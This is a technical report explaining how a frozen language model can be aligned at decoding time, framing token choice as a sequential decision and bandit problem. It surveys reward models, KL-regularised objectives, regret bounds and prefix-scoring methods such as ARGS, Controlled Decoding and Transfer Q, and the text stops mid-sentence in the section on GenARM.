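# Aligning a frozen language model as it generates: token choice as a sequential decision and bandit problem

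## Frozen models, token-by-token generation and the basic terms

A large language model is a statistical model that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. A separate procedure, called decoding, uses those probabilities to produce a response. Developers usually fit a model to people's wishes by training it further, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine the probabilities. Decoding-time alignment, also called inference-time alignment, leaves the weights alone and changes the decoding instead. Researchers call the unchanged model the frozen model or base model. Choosing each piece of text then becomes a decision problem. The system must choose what to add now, although people will judge only the finished response and their preferences may still be unknown.

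### Tokens and prefixes

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. The prompt plus the tokens generated so far make up the prefix. The network condenses the prefix into a hidden state, a list of some thousands of numbers, and combines it with each vocabulary token's vector to get that token's raw score, or logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them gives probabilities that add up to one. The decoder picks a token and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer prefix. The response ends when the decoder picks the end-of-sequence token (EOS), which carries no text.

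We use one toy example throughout. Given the prompt "How was the concert?", the model can produce only six responses, each two words followed by EOS. The first word is "It" with probability 0.5, "Great" with 0.4 or "Purple" with 0.1. After "It", the second word is "rocked" (0.4), "dragged" (0.35) or "ended" (0.25). After "Great", it is "fun" (0.9) or "noise" (0.1), and after "Purple", it is always "haze". The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "It rocked" has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and "Great fun" has 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

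### Ways of decoding

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Here it produces "It rocked" and misses "Great fun", which is more probable as a whole but starts with the second most probable word. Beam search keeps and extends several prefixes at each step. With a beam width of two, it keeps both "It" and "Great", and finds "Great fun". Widths of two to five are usually enough, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), though chat systems have largely replaced beam search with sampling.

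Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so "Great fun" turns up in 36 percent of runs and "Purple haze" in 10 percent. The weakness of plain sampling is that it sometimes picks implausible tokens such as "Purple". Aboulalaâ points out that if such tokens hold 3 percent of the probability at each step, a 500-token response will almost certainly contain one, and the rest of the response then builds on it. Top-k truncation keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities before the draw. With k = 2, "Purple" disappears and "It" rises to 0.56. Top-p truncation is similar but keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold such as 0.9.

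Best-of-N samples N finished responses, scores each by an outside measure and returns the one with the highest score. If "It dragged", which has a probability of 0.175, scores highest, best-of-N will return it 54 percent of the time with four samples and 95 percent of the time with sixteen.

Of these rules, only best-of-N uses anything beyond the model's own probabilities, and a probable response is not necessarily a good one. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stahlberg and Byrne searched for the single most probable output of machine translation models and often found the empty string. Better search for probable text can therefore make the output worse, so steering requires a score from a source other than the model's probabilities.

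### Changing the weights or changing the decoding

In this report, alignment means only that the output scores well on a stated reward or suits a particular user's preference. Whether the reward should be maximised is a separate question.

The standard way to align a language model is to change its weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method of that name, RLHF, as having three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect people's comparisons between pairs of responses and train a second model to predict which response people prefer. Finally, they have the first model generate responses, score them with the second, and adjust the first model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which set the pattern, used about 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts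 for the second and 31,000 for the third.

The first reason to look for an alternative to training is the computation it takes. Lambert reports that the developers of the open model Olmo 3.1 Think 32B continued their best reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 graphics processors, or about 113,000 processor-hours, and that working out a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computation of the final runs. These figures are for a large reasoning model whose last stage used tasks with checkable answers, so they don't estimate the computation needed to teach a model one person's taste. But tastes differ, and a developer who fine-tunes for each user has to repeat the training each time. New users are a further problem, according to *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), because fine-tuning is too slow and methods that rely on a user's history have none to use. Another reason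 is that training yields a static model, as *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) puts it, whereas a decoder can switch to a new reward between responses.

Keeping the model frozen, however, moves much of the computation from training to generation. Welleck and colleagues cite the AlpacaFarm experiment, in which best-of-N with an untouched model was competitive with a model that had gone through RLHF. With N = 1,024, this meant generating 1,024 responses for each one shown. Methods that steer every token score candidate tokens at each step instead. With ten candidates per step, a 500-token response requires 5,000 scorings.

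Alignment through training and alignment during decoding can be combined. Generic training produces a fluent assistant, which decoding then adapts to the individual user. Lambert uses "base model" only for a model fresh from its initial training on large amounts of text, before any instruction tuning. In work on decoding, the term means whatever model the decoder starts from, which has often already had some alignment training. Qu and colleagues, for example, steer the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen models.

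The methods a builder can use depend on their access to the model. Best-of-N needs only finished text and a scorer, so it works through any commercial interface. Token-level steering needs the next-token probabilities or the logits, which Welleck and colleagues observe that providers increasingly withhold, partly for security. Adjusting hidden states, which *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) counts among the ways to control output during decoding, requires access to the model's internals. *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (Shin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the internals unchanged but requires an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and the response together. Advocates of decoding-time methods often recommend them for models whose weights are unavailable, but users with a text-only interface are mostly limited to best-of-N.

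### Reward models and the KL-regularised objective

The expected score that a user would give a response is its utility, written u. Systems can seldom ask the user about every candidate, so they use a reward model, a trained scorer that stands in for the user's judgement. Its usual form is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Developers fit it to pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 at

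σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 percent chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

Maximising r alone is risky, because a reward model is only a proxy and some bad responses score well on it. The usual remedy is a penalty for straying from the base model. Write p for the base model's distribution over responses and π for the distribution that the steered system produces. The KL-regularised objective is to choose π so as to maximise

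E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ p),

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ p), is the average of log(π(y | x) / p(y | x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π favours responses that p makes rare. (The survey by Welleck and colleagues prints the expectation over p instead, which must be a slip: the reward term would then not depend on π at all.) The best π has a closed form:

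π(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. A large β leaves the base model almost unchanged, and as β approaches zero only the highest-scoring responses survive.

Suppose the user who asks about the concert values candour, and the reward is 1 for "It dragged" and 0 for the other five responses. The formula then gives these percentages:

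| Response | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rocked | 20.0 | 15.4 | 9.4 |
| It dragged | 17.5 | 36.6 | 61.0 |
| It ended | 12.5 | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| Great fun | 36.0 | 27.7 | 17.0 |
| Great noise | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Purple haze | 10.0 | 7.7 | 4.7 |

At β = 1, the base model scores 0.175 on the objective. A system that always answered "It dragged" would receive the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 1.74, for a total of −0.74. The distribution in the table scores 0.26, the highest possible. At β = 0.5, the steered system opens with "It" 76 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, although "It" alone receives no reward. To make this shift, a decoder that works token by token needs a value function, which scores how good the completions of an unfinished response are likely to be.

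### Decisions over time, bandits and regret

The general framework for choices of this kind is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a transition rule that determines which state follows an action, and rewards. In Lambert's example of a thermostat, the state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, the transition is the physics of the room, and the reward is one point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target. For text, the state is the prefix, the action is the next token, the transition appends that token to the prefix, and the reward comes at the end. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and a language model with its decoder is a policy. RLHF usually treats the whole response as a single action with a single reward, which makes it a bandit problem.

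A bandit problem is a repeated choice in which the learner sees the outcome only of the option it took. In the multi-armed version, there is a fixed list of options, or arms, each with an unknown average reward. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, illustrate the difficulty with two arms. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise nothing, so it is better on average. Suppose a learner tries each arm once and then always takes the one with the higher average so far. With probability 0.25, arm 2 gives nothing on its first try, and the learner never takes it again. If the learner saw both rewards in every round, it would soon correct the mistake. It must therefore balance exploration, trying options to find out about them, against exploitation, taking the option that looks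 best.

Regret measures how well it does so. The loss in each round is the expected reward of the best available choice minus that of the choice made, and regret is the sum of these losses over all rounds. The stuck learner loses 0.25 every round, or about 2,500 after 10,000 rounds. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, and the average loss per round then shrinks towards zero. For example, if regret grows with the square root of T and is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 a round, it will reach 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 a round. Regret of T^(2/3) is also sublinear, but it would be about 464 after 10,000 rounds and 10,000 after a million, ten times the square-root figure.

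The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) gets close to the square-root rate. For each arm, it adds a margin for uncertainty to the average reward so far, and it plays the arm with the highest total. For rewards between 0 and 1, Foster and Rakhlin use the margin √(2 log(2T²A/δ) / n), where A is the number of arms, n is the number of times the learner has played this arm, and δ is the tolerated chance that some margin is too small. In the two-arm example, with T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin after one play is 6.75, so arm 2 still totals 6.75 after a first reward of 0. Arm 1 falls to 5.27 after its second play, and the rule goes back to arm 2 in round four. This caution can keep the rule playing a worse arm for a long time, because the margin is still 0.68 after 100 plays and rewards only range from 0 to 1.

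UCB's regret is of order √(AT), up to a logarithmic factor, and no algorithm can improve on √(AT) in the worst case. This bound is useless for text if every response counts as an arm, because 50,000 tokens and 20 positions allow about 10⁹⁴ responses. The learner has to use what it learns about one response to estimate the rewards of others. A contextual bandit shows the learner some information before each choice, such as the prompt. A linear bandit assumes that an option's expected reward is the dot product of an unknown vector θ and a known list of the option's d features, so every observation gives information about θ and therefore about all options. Shin and colleagues build on the linear bandit in their tokenized bandit, where the learner composes each response token by token, without revision, and sees a score only at the end.

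For linear contextual bandits, UCB methods have regret of order d√T up to logarithms, where d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. *Contextual Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm for Semiparametric Reward Model* (2019) cites a matching lower bound for the case of unlimited arms. Replacing dependence on the number of arms with dependence on the number of features is a large improvement, but language models use many features. With d = 1,000 and T = 10,000, d√T is 100,000, ten times the largest possible regret when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound becomes informative only after about a million rounds.

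## Setting up the decision problem: actions, feedback and the standard of comparison

A regret bound such as d√T applies to text generation only once the builder has defined a round, an action and a reward, and specified what the system doesn't know, when feedback arrives and what to compare the result with. Researchers make these choices differently, and a guarantee for one set of choices seldom carries over to another.

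### Tokens, blocks and whole responses as actions

The smallest action is a single token. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, state the Markov decision process for text formally:

- **State:** the prefix sₜ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt and the y's are the tokens so far.
- **Action:** the next token yₜ, from the vocabulary.
- **Transition:** the next state is the old prefix with yₜ appended, with probability 1.
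- **Reward:** 0 for every token except EOS. Choosing EOS earns r(x, y), the reward of the finished response.

In the concert example, choosing "It" earns no reward and always leads to the prefix "How was the concert? It". Choosing "dragged" also earns no reward, and choosing EOS then earns 1. In *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), generation also stops when the response reaches a token budget. Under the rule above, a response cut off this way earns no reward, so a builder has to decide what it should earn.

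An action can also be a block of tokens or the whole response. Larger actions mean fewer decisions with more options each. Shin and colleagues use 15 candidate tokens at each of 30 positions in their simulation. With these sizes, a token-level decoder makes 30 decisions with 15 options each. A decoder that chooses blocks of five tokens makes six decisions with 759,375 options each, and one that chooses whole responses makes a single decision with 15³⁰ options (about 1.9 × 10³⁵).

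The options can also be language models rather than pieces of text. In *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), the decoder chooses which of several models will supply the next token. With two models, the decoder has only two options per step, but it can't produce a token that neither model proposes.

### Why known transitions make this a bandit problem

When a decoder appends "dragged" to "It", the result is always "It dragged". The learner therefore only has to learn how good each response is, whereas in most decision processes it must also learn the effects of its actions, such as how fast a heater warms a room. Because each sequence of token choices fixes one response, a learner that picks tokens gets the same information from the same ratings as one that picks whole responses. For this reason, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster,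 Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) calls the problem statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit over whole responses.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same observation to criticise how developers train reasoning models. It argues that generating tokens merely builds the option that the bandit learner then tries. Popular training methods also split the final reward evenly over all tokens, so they don't identify which tokens helped. On arithmetic problems, supervised training on the model's own responses, sorted into correct and incorrect, performed about as well as the reinforcement learning method GRPO.

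For a decoder, however, building the option is the hard part. A computer that scored a billion responses a second would need about six billion billion years to score all 1.9 × 10³⁵. Storing a value for every prefix is also impractical, since there are about 1.4 × 10³⁴ unfinished ones. The token-level view helps only if the system can calculate a good score for any prefix as it comes up. It then needs 15 scorings at each of 30 positions, or 450 in all.

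Foster and colleagues count separately the ratings an algorithm requests and the samples it draws from the model. They assume that differences in reward are linear in d known features, and they measure success by the KL-regularised objective. An earlier algorithm needs on the order of d²/ε² ratings to come within ε of the optimum, even if the base model rarely produces good responses. But in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must either request ratings for at least an eighth of all responses or draw a number of samples that grows with coverage, up to a cap that is exponential in 1/β or in d. Coverage is the largest ratio of the target policy's probability for a response to the base model's. The proof uses a problem with one good response, unknown to the algorithm, that the base model rarely produces. The algorithm can either search blindly through the possible preference vectors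 or sample until that response appears.

The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to both limits. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model but requests ratings only for pairs whose features differ in a direction it has not yet explored. Poor coverage therefore increases the computation required but not the number of ratings.

Working token by token can reduce this computation. If the target policy makes each token at most twice as likely as the base model does, it can still make a 30-token response 2³⁰, or about 1.1 billion, times as likely. The running time of a second algorithm by Foster and colleagues depends on the per-token ratio of 2, not the whole-response ratio of 1.1 billion. However, this algorithm requires a stronger assumption, that the best policy has a simple linear form at every token. A reward that is linear for whole responses doesn't guarantee this.

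### What is unknown and when feedback arrives

If the system has a reward model and takes its scores as the goal, there is nothing to learn. The task is planning, and the only obstacle is computation. If the goal is a particular user's unknown utility, the system must show responses and learn from the reactions. Shin and colleagues also consider a case in between, where utility is

u(x, y) = γ · v(p(x, y)) + (1 − γ) · f(x, y).

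Here v is a known function of the base model's probability for the response, f is the unknown part of the user's taste, and γ sets their relative weight.

Feedback can arrive at the end or along the way. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, call these outcome supervision and process supervision. They prove that, for learning from stored data, final scores are nearly as good as scores for each step. Their method fits step rewards whose sums match the final scores, then hands these to any algorithm that expects step rewards. The extra error is at most of order

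H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R| / δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored examples, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. C measures coverage step by step: how much more often the new policy takes an action in a state than the policy that collected the data.

Step-level coverage can be exponentially better than coverage of whole trajectories, because many trajectories may pass through the same state. This advantage disappears in text generation when the state is the prefix, because two different prefixes never lead to the same state. The last prefix and the last token together make up the whole response, so C is exactly as large as the ratio for whole responses.

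*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to a learner that collects its own data. Its bound for final scores is about H times worse than a standard bound for step scores, or about 30 times worse for a 30-token response. The final-score bound also contains a coverage term, here for all the policies that the learner considers. If those policies can produce each of the 1.9 × 10³⁵ responses to a prompt, the term is at least that large. The bound is useful for text only if the learner considers far fewer policies.

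The same paper also constructs a two-step problem, with known transitions and rewards that depend on d features, in which final scores are far worse than step scores. About d²/ε² trials are enough with a score for each step, but any algorithm that sees only the total needs a number of trials exponential in d. This is because the step rewards are easy to learn separately, while their sum can be as hard to learn as a reward that is zero for nearly every choice. Known transitions alone therefore don't make final scores as good as step scores, and a builder who can get reliable step scores should use them.

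People can hardly rate a single word such as "It" on its own, so ratings of individual steps are rare for ordinary text. They are more natural for agents that use software tools. *OLIVIA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats each tool choice by a frozen model as a bandit round with an immediate reward.

Feedback can also be a comparison between two responses, which under the Bradley–Terry model reveals only differences in reward. Chen and colleagues handle this by comparing each new response with one from a fixed reference policy. The number of trials grows with length and accuracy at the same rate as it does when the feedback is a score, but the constants depend on how reliably the user picks the better response. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), each user chooses among the responses offered. After every choice, the learner refits a reward model with a part shared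 by all users and a part for each individual.

### The tokenized bandit

The tokenized bandit of Shin and colleagues runs for T rounds, and round t goes as follows:

1. A user submits a query xₜ.
2. The system adds one token at a time from a vocabulary of n tokens. It can't take a token back, and it must finish with EOS within L tokens.
3. The user sees the finished response yₜ and returns one noisy reward, rₜ = uₜ(yₜ) + ηₜ, where uₜ is the utility for this query and the noise ηₜ is never larger than σ in either direction.
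4. The system updates its estimates and waits for the next query.

Regret compares each response with the best complete response to the same query:

Regret = Σₜ [ max over y of uₜ(y) − uₜ(yₜ) ], averaged over any randomness in the choices.

Shin and colleagues write the benchmark slightly differently, as the expected value of the highest noisy reward. Their formula applies a single noise term to all responses in a round, so the noise cancels if its mean is zero, which leaves the regret above. If each response had its own noise, the benchmark would include luck. With 10³⁵ responses, the luckiest good one could gain almost σ, and even a perfect system would appear to lose that much in every round.

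The problem comes in two versions. In the tokenized linear bandit, queries may change from round to round, and utility is linear in a known embedding of the query and response. In the tokenized multi-armed bandit, the query stays the same and utility need not be linear. Without further assumptions, learning in either version can take exponentially many rounds.

Shin and colleagues call their problem a bandit, not a Markov decision process, but choosing tokens within each round is the decision process defined above.

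The ban on taking tokens back is a real constraint when the user watches the text appear. Otherwise, it limits how the software searches for a response. Without the ban, the software could privately draft ten responses, score them with its current estimate of u and show the highest-scoring one. This wouldn't change what it can learn from a single rating, but it could find better responses with the same estimate.

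The two settings also differ in how they score unfinished responses. In the token-level process, a prefix receives no reward, and its value under the best policy is the highest final reward still reachable from it. For the user who prefers candour, that value is 1 for "It" and 0 for "Great". In the tokenized bandit, u assigns a number directly to each unfinished response, and the algorithms use that number to choose tokens. If u were 0.2 for "It" and 0.6 for "Great", an algorithm given the exact values of u would still open with "Great" and miss the best response. Shin and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, so their guarantees depend on how well those assumptions fit real text.

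### The best response or a distribution near the base model

In the tokenized bandit, the standard of comparison is the single best response. Much of the theory of alignment instead uses the KL-regularised optimum, a distribution near the base model. The same system can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

In the concert example with β = 1, a system that always answers "It dragged" has no regret against the best response. Under the KL-regularised objective, however, it loses about 1.0 in every round, because it scores −0.74 and the optimum scores 0.26. The KL-regularised optimum answers "It dragged" only 36.6 percent of the time, so against the best response it loses 0.634 in every round, or about 6,300 over 10,000 rounds.

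The KL-regularised standard also allows much smaller regret bounds. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) treats each response as one action with one score and proves that regret grows only with the logarithm of T. The objective is curved around its optimum, so an error of size e in the estimated reward lowers the objective by about e²/β. If the error after t rounds is about 1/√t, the errors over 10,000 rounds add up to about 198, but their squares add up to only about 10. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) obtains logarithmic regret for pairwise feedback too, without an exploration bonus, because the KL penalty keeps every candidate policy close enough to the base model that ordinary sampling explores sufficiently.

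Logarithmic regret does not show that these algorithms learn a user's favourite response faster. A system's shortfall from the best response y* is at most its KL-regularised shortfall plus β · log(1/p(y*)), where p(y*) is the base model's probability for that response. To keep the sum of the second term over T rounds to order √T, β must shrink roughly like 1/√T. But the logarithmic bound is proportional to 1/β, so the total bound is again of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

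Some decoding methods use a penalty that resembles the KL penalty on a whole response but isn't equivalent to it. The whole-response penalty equals the expected sum of the penalties for its tokens, so a decoder can apply it token by token if the value of each prefix accounts for future penalties. In both *Transfer Q* and *Collab*, Chakraborty and colleagues define the ideal decoder with a penalty on the current token and a value that ignores later penalties. In the concert example with a penalty strength of 1, this rule generates "It dragged" 43 percent of the time instead of 37 percent and scores 0.23 on the whole-response objective instead of 0.26.

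The gap widens with response length because the rule applies the full reward again at every token. Suppose only one 30-token response earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and the base model gives each of its tokens probability 0.5. The token-by-token rule makes that response about 33,000 times as likely as the whole-response formula does at the same strength. A value of β from one kind of paper therefore can't be used unchanged in the other.

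Shin and colleagues leave open how to combine the tokenized bandit with a KL penalty. They suggest defining utility over distributions instead of single responses, but say it is unclear how to express this as a multi-armed bandit. The token-level algorithm of Foster and colleagues comes close because it learns an unknown reward from ratings of whole responses under a KL penalty. However, it can return to earlier prefixes, and its guarantee covers only the final policy, while a user who has to read every response also cares about the losses during learning.

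### Choosing a formulation

| Formulation | What the system doesn't know | Feedback | Usual standard | Suitable job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with a known reward | Nothing, but search is expensive | None needed | Highest reward, or the KL-regularised objective | Applying an existing reward model to a frozen model |
| Whole-response bandit | The reward of each response | One score per response | Best response, or the KL-regularised objective | Learning a preference when the system can draft and compare full responses |
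| Tokenized bandit | The user's utility | One noisy score per response | Best response to each query | Learning from scores while composing text without revision |
| Pairwise feedback | Differences in reward | A choice between two responses | Best response, or the KL-regularised objective | Learning from users who would rather compare than score |
| Feedback per step | The reward of each step | A score after every step | Best action in each situation | Tool use and other work with checkable steps |

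A working system usually needs more than one row. A company that wants every reply to meet a fixed style guide can train a scorer once and then only plan. An assistant that adapts to one person has to learn from scores or comparisons and also plan in every round, because an estimate of the person's taste doesn't by itself produce a response that scores well. If the search for that response is poor, regret keeps growing however accurate the estimate becomes.

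## Steering with a known reward: scoring unfinished responses

A decoder that works token by token needs a score for prefixes even when the reward is known, as with the company's style guide. The KL-regularised objective determines exactly what that score should be, and practical methods approximate it in different ways.

### The exact next-token rule

Under the KL-regularised optimum, each response has a probability proportional to p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Call the second factor the response's tilt. For a prefix s, let V(s) be the average tilt of the responses that the base model produces when it continues from s:

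V(s) = E[exp(r(x, y) / β) | s].

The steered probability of a prefix is the sum of the steered probabilities of all responses that begin with it. This sum equals p(s) · V(s) / Z(x), because p(s) is the base model's chance of reaching s and V(s) is the average tilt from there on. Write sa for the prefix s followed by the token a. Dividing the steered probability of sa by that of s gives the probability of the next token:

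π(a | s) = p(a | s) · V(sa) / V(s).

V(s) is the same for every candidate token, so the decoder only has to multiply each token's base probability by V(sa) and rescale. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that sampling token by token with the exact V reproduces the whole-response optimum.

For example, suppose the base model starts with token A with probability 0.8 and token B with probability 0.2. Every completion of A has a tilt of 1. B has two equally likely completions, with tilts of 1 and 9. Then V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 5. The products are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 5 = 1, which sum to Z = 1.8, so the steered decoder picks A with probability 0.444 and B with probability 0.556. After B, the weights are 0.5 × 1 and 0.5 × 9, so the completion with tilt 9 gets probability 0.9. The full response with tilt 9 therefore has probability 0.556 × 0.9 = 0.5,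 up from 0.1 under the base model. The whole-response formula gives the same result, 0.1 × 9 / 1.8 = 0.5.

V is hard to compute because it is an average over every possible completion. A decoder can estimate it by sampling completions, but the estimate is poor when a few rare completions account for most of the tilt. If one completion in a hundred is good, ten samples will include no good ones about 90 percent of the time. Errors in V can also build up as the response gets longer.

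### Expected reward, exponential average and best reachable reward

Several methods score a prefix by the expected reward of its completions and then exponentiate, which differs from averaging the exponentials. With β = 1, tilts of 1 and 9 correspond to rewards of 0 and 2.20, so B's expected reward is 1.10. Exponentiating that gives a weight of 3, while averaging the exponentials gives 5. Other methods use the highest reward still reachable, which is 2.20 after B and gives a weight of 9.

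| Score for a prefix | Weight of B (A = 1) | Probability of B | Probability of the best response | KL-regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 3 | 0.429 | 0.386 | 0.555 |
| Exponential average (exact) | 5 | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.588 |
| Highest reachable reward | 9 | 0.692 | 0.623 | 0.549 |

The expected reward would be the right score if the decoder steered only the current token and the base model wrote the rest. But the decoder will steer the later tokens too, so it will reach B's better completion more than half the time, which makes the expected reward too low. The highest reachable reward is too high because it ignores later penalties. The exact score, in units of reward, is β · log V(s), which is 1.61 for B.

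Expected reward is a good approximation when β is large compared with the differences in reward, but it can be far off when β is small. Suppose β = 0.1, and 1 percent of the completions after some token earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The expected reward is 0.01, so using it multiplies the token's weight by e^0.1, or about 1.11. The exact multiplier is 0.99 + 0.01 · e¹⁰, or about 221.

However, expected reward is more convenient because one trained scorer works for every β. Scorers for two rewards can also be added, since the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. A scorer for V works for only one β and one combination of rewards.

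### Scoring prefixes with an ordinary reward model

The cheapest option for a builder who already has a reward model is to apply it to prefixes. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the base model's k most probable tokens and score each one by

LM(a | s) + w · r(sa),

where LM(a | s) is the base model's output for the token and w is the reward weight. The decoder takes the token with the highest score or samples among the k. If LM is the log-probability and the decoder samples at temperature 1, this matches the exact rule over those k tokens whenever w · r(sa) equals log V(sa) up to a constant.

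The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowd workers marked the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The reward model scored the workers' preferred reply higher in 74.6 percent of the validation pairs. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, average reward rose by 19.56 percent over greedy decoding. The same reward model guided the decoder and scored the results, so some rise was to be expected. GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts and rated ARGS as good as or better than greedy decoding for 64 percent of them, top-k sampling for 54 percent and top-p sampling for 55 percent. These figures include ties, so the last two don't show that ARGS won more often than it lost.

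Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, object that such reward models have learned only from complete responses. The training loss depends only on the scores for responses that end in EOS, so the scores for prefixes could change arbitrarily without affecting it. Whether a prefix score is useful therefore depends on how the network happens to generalise. Rashid and colleagues also examined this kind of guidance in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024).

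Newer results suggest that the generalisation depends on the models. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, ran ARGS on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and a strong reward model of the same size, accuracy rose from 44.1 to 51.4 percent. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, accuracy fell from 39.5 to 37.3 percent.

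### Training a scorer on the base model's completions

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a separate network for the job, which they call a prefix scorer. Its target is M(s), the expected reward when the base model completes s, and the decoder samples in proportion to

p(a | s) · exp(λ · M(sa)),

where λ sets the strength of steering.

The paper compares two ways of training the scorer:

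- **CD-FUDGE** generates full responses with the base model and trains the scorer to predict the final reward from every prefix. In the example above, B leads to a reward of 0 half the time and 2.20 the other half, so the squared error is smallest at a prediction of 1.10.
- **CD-Q** trains the score of each prefix to match the average score one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Only finished responses use the actual reward. The training responses can come from another source, but the method needs the base model's next-token probabilities.

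Either method would learn the exact value V if the builder replaced the reward r with exp(r/β) and used the prediction directly as the weight.

Besides steering each token, the decoder can use the scorer to choose among blocks of tokens. The base model samples K continuations of, say, 32 tokens, the decoder keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and the process repeats. Mudgal and colleagues tested both uses on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. When the reward was response length, choosing among 6 blocks at a time gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50.

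Helpfulness and harmlessness were harder to improve. Steering each token did little better than the other methods. Choosing blocks did substantially better, but not as well as best-of-K. The prefix scorers were probably part of the problem. On pairs of finished test responses, they gave the higher score to the one people preferred about 63 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the reward model that had supplied their training targets.

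A scorer trained for one base model can be useful with another. Mudgal and colleagues attached the CD-Q scorer to larger PaLM 2 models without retraining it and got results comparable to best-of-K. Developers who often change base models may therefore not need to train a new scorer each time, at least within one model family.

### Borrowing completions from an aligned model

*Transfer Q* avoids training a scorer by using a model that someone has already aligned. For each of ten candidate tokens, the aligned model writes one completion, and the reward model scores the result. If q is the aligned model's distribution and r̂(sa) is the score of that completion, the decoder samples in proportion to

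q(a | s) · exp(r̂(sa) / α),

where α sets the strength of steering. Chakraborty and colleagues want to estimate the highest reachable reward, and completions from an aligned model come closer to it than the base model's do.

This formula starts from the aligned model q instead of the base model p, so it applies the reward twice. Suppose q is the exact KL-regularised optimum in the example with A and B. Its completions of B have an expected reward of 1.98. With α = 1 and exact expectations, the decoder picks B with probability 0.90 and produces the best response 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the optimum. The paper bounds the KL divergence from the unaligned model by (1/β + T/α) · r_max, where T is the response length and r_max is the largest reward. For 100 tokens, α = 1 and r_max = 1, the second term alone is 100, so the bound guarantees little about how close long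 responses stay to the base model.

A second version of the method handles a model already aligned with a different reward. It multiplies each completion's reward by the completion's probability under the ideal model for the new reward, divided by its probability under the available model. This ratio contains a normalising constant that differs between candidate tokens, and one completion per candidate isn't enough to estimate that constant.

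In three set-ups with 300 prompts each, GPT-4 rated Transfer Q as good as or better than the aligned model alone in 70 to 77 percent of comparisons. The aligned models came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Against Controlled Decoding, the figure was 65 to 67 percent. The version of Controlled Decoding tested was an approximation without a trained prefix scorer, so the experiment doesn't show that borrowing completions is better than training a scorer. In *Collab*, Chakraborty and colleagues switch between models using a similar long-term score, and report wins or ties against earlier decoding methods in up to 72 percent of GPT-4's comparisons.

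### Reward models that score each token

GenARM changes the form of the reward model so that every token has its own score. The reward of a response is the sum of log-probabilities from a second language model, π_r:

r(x, y) = Σₜ log π_r(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Developers train π_r on ordinary pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, so that preferred responses have higher sums. The decoder then samples in proportion to

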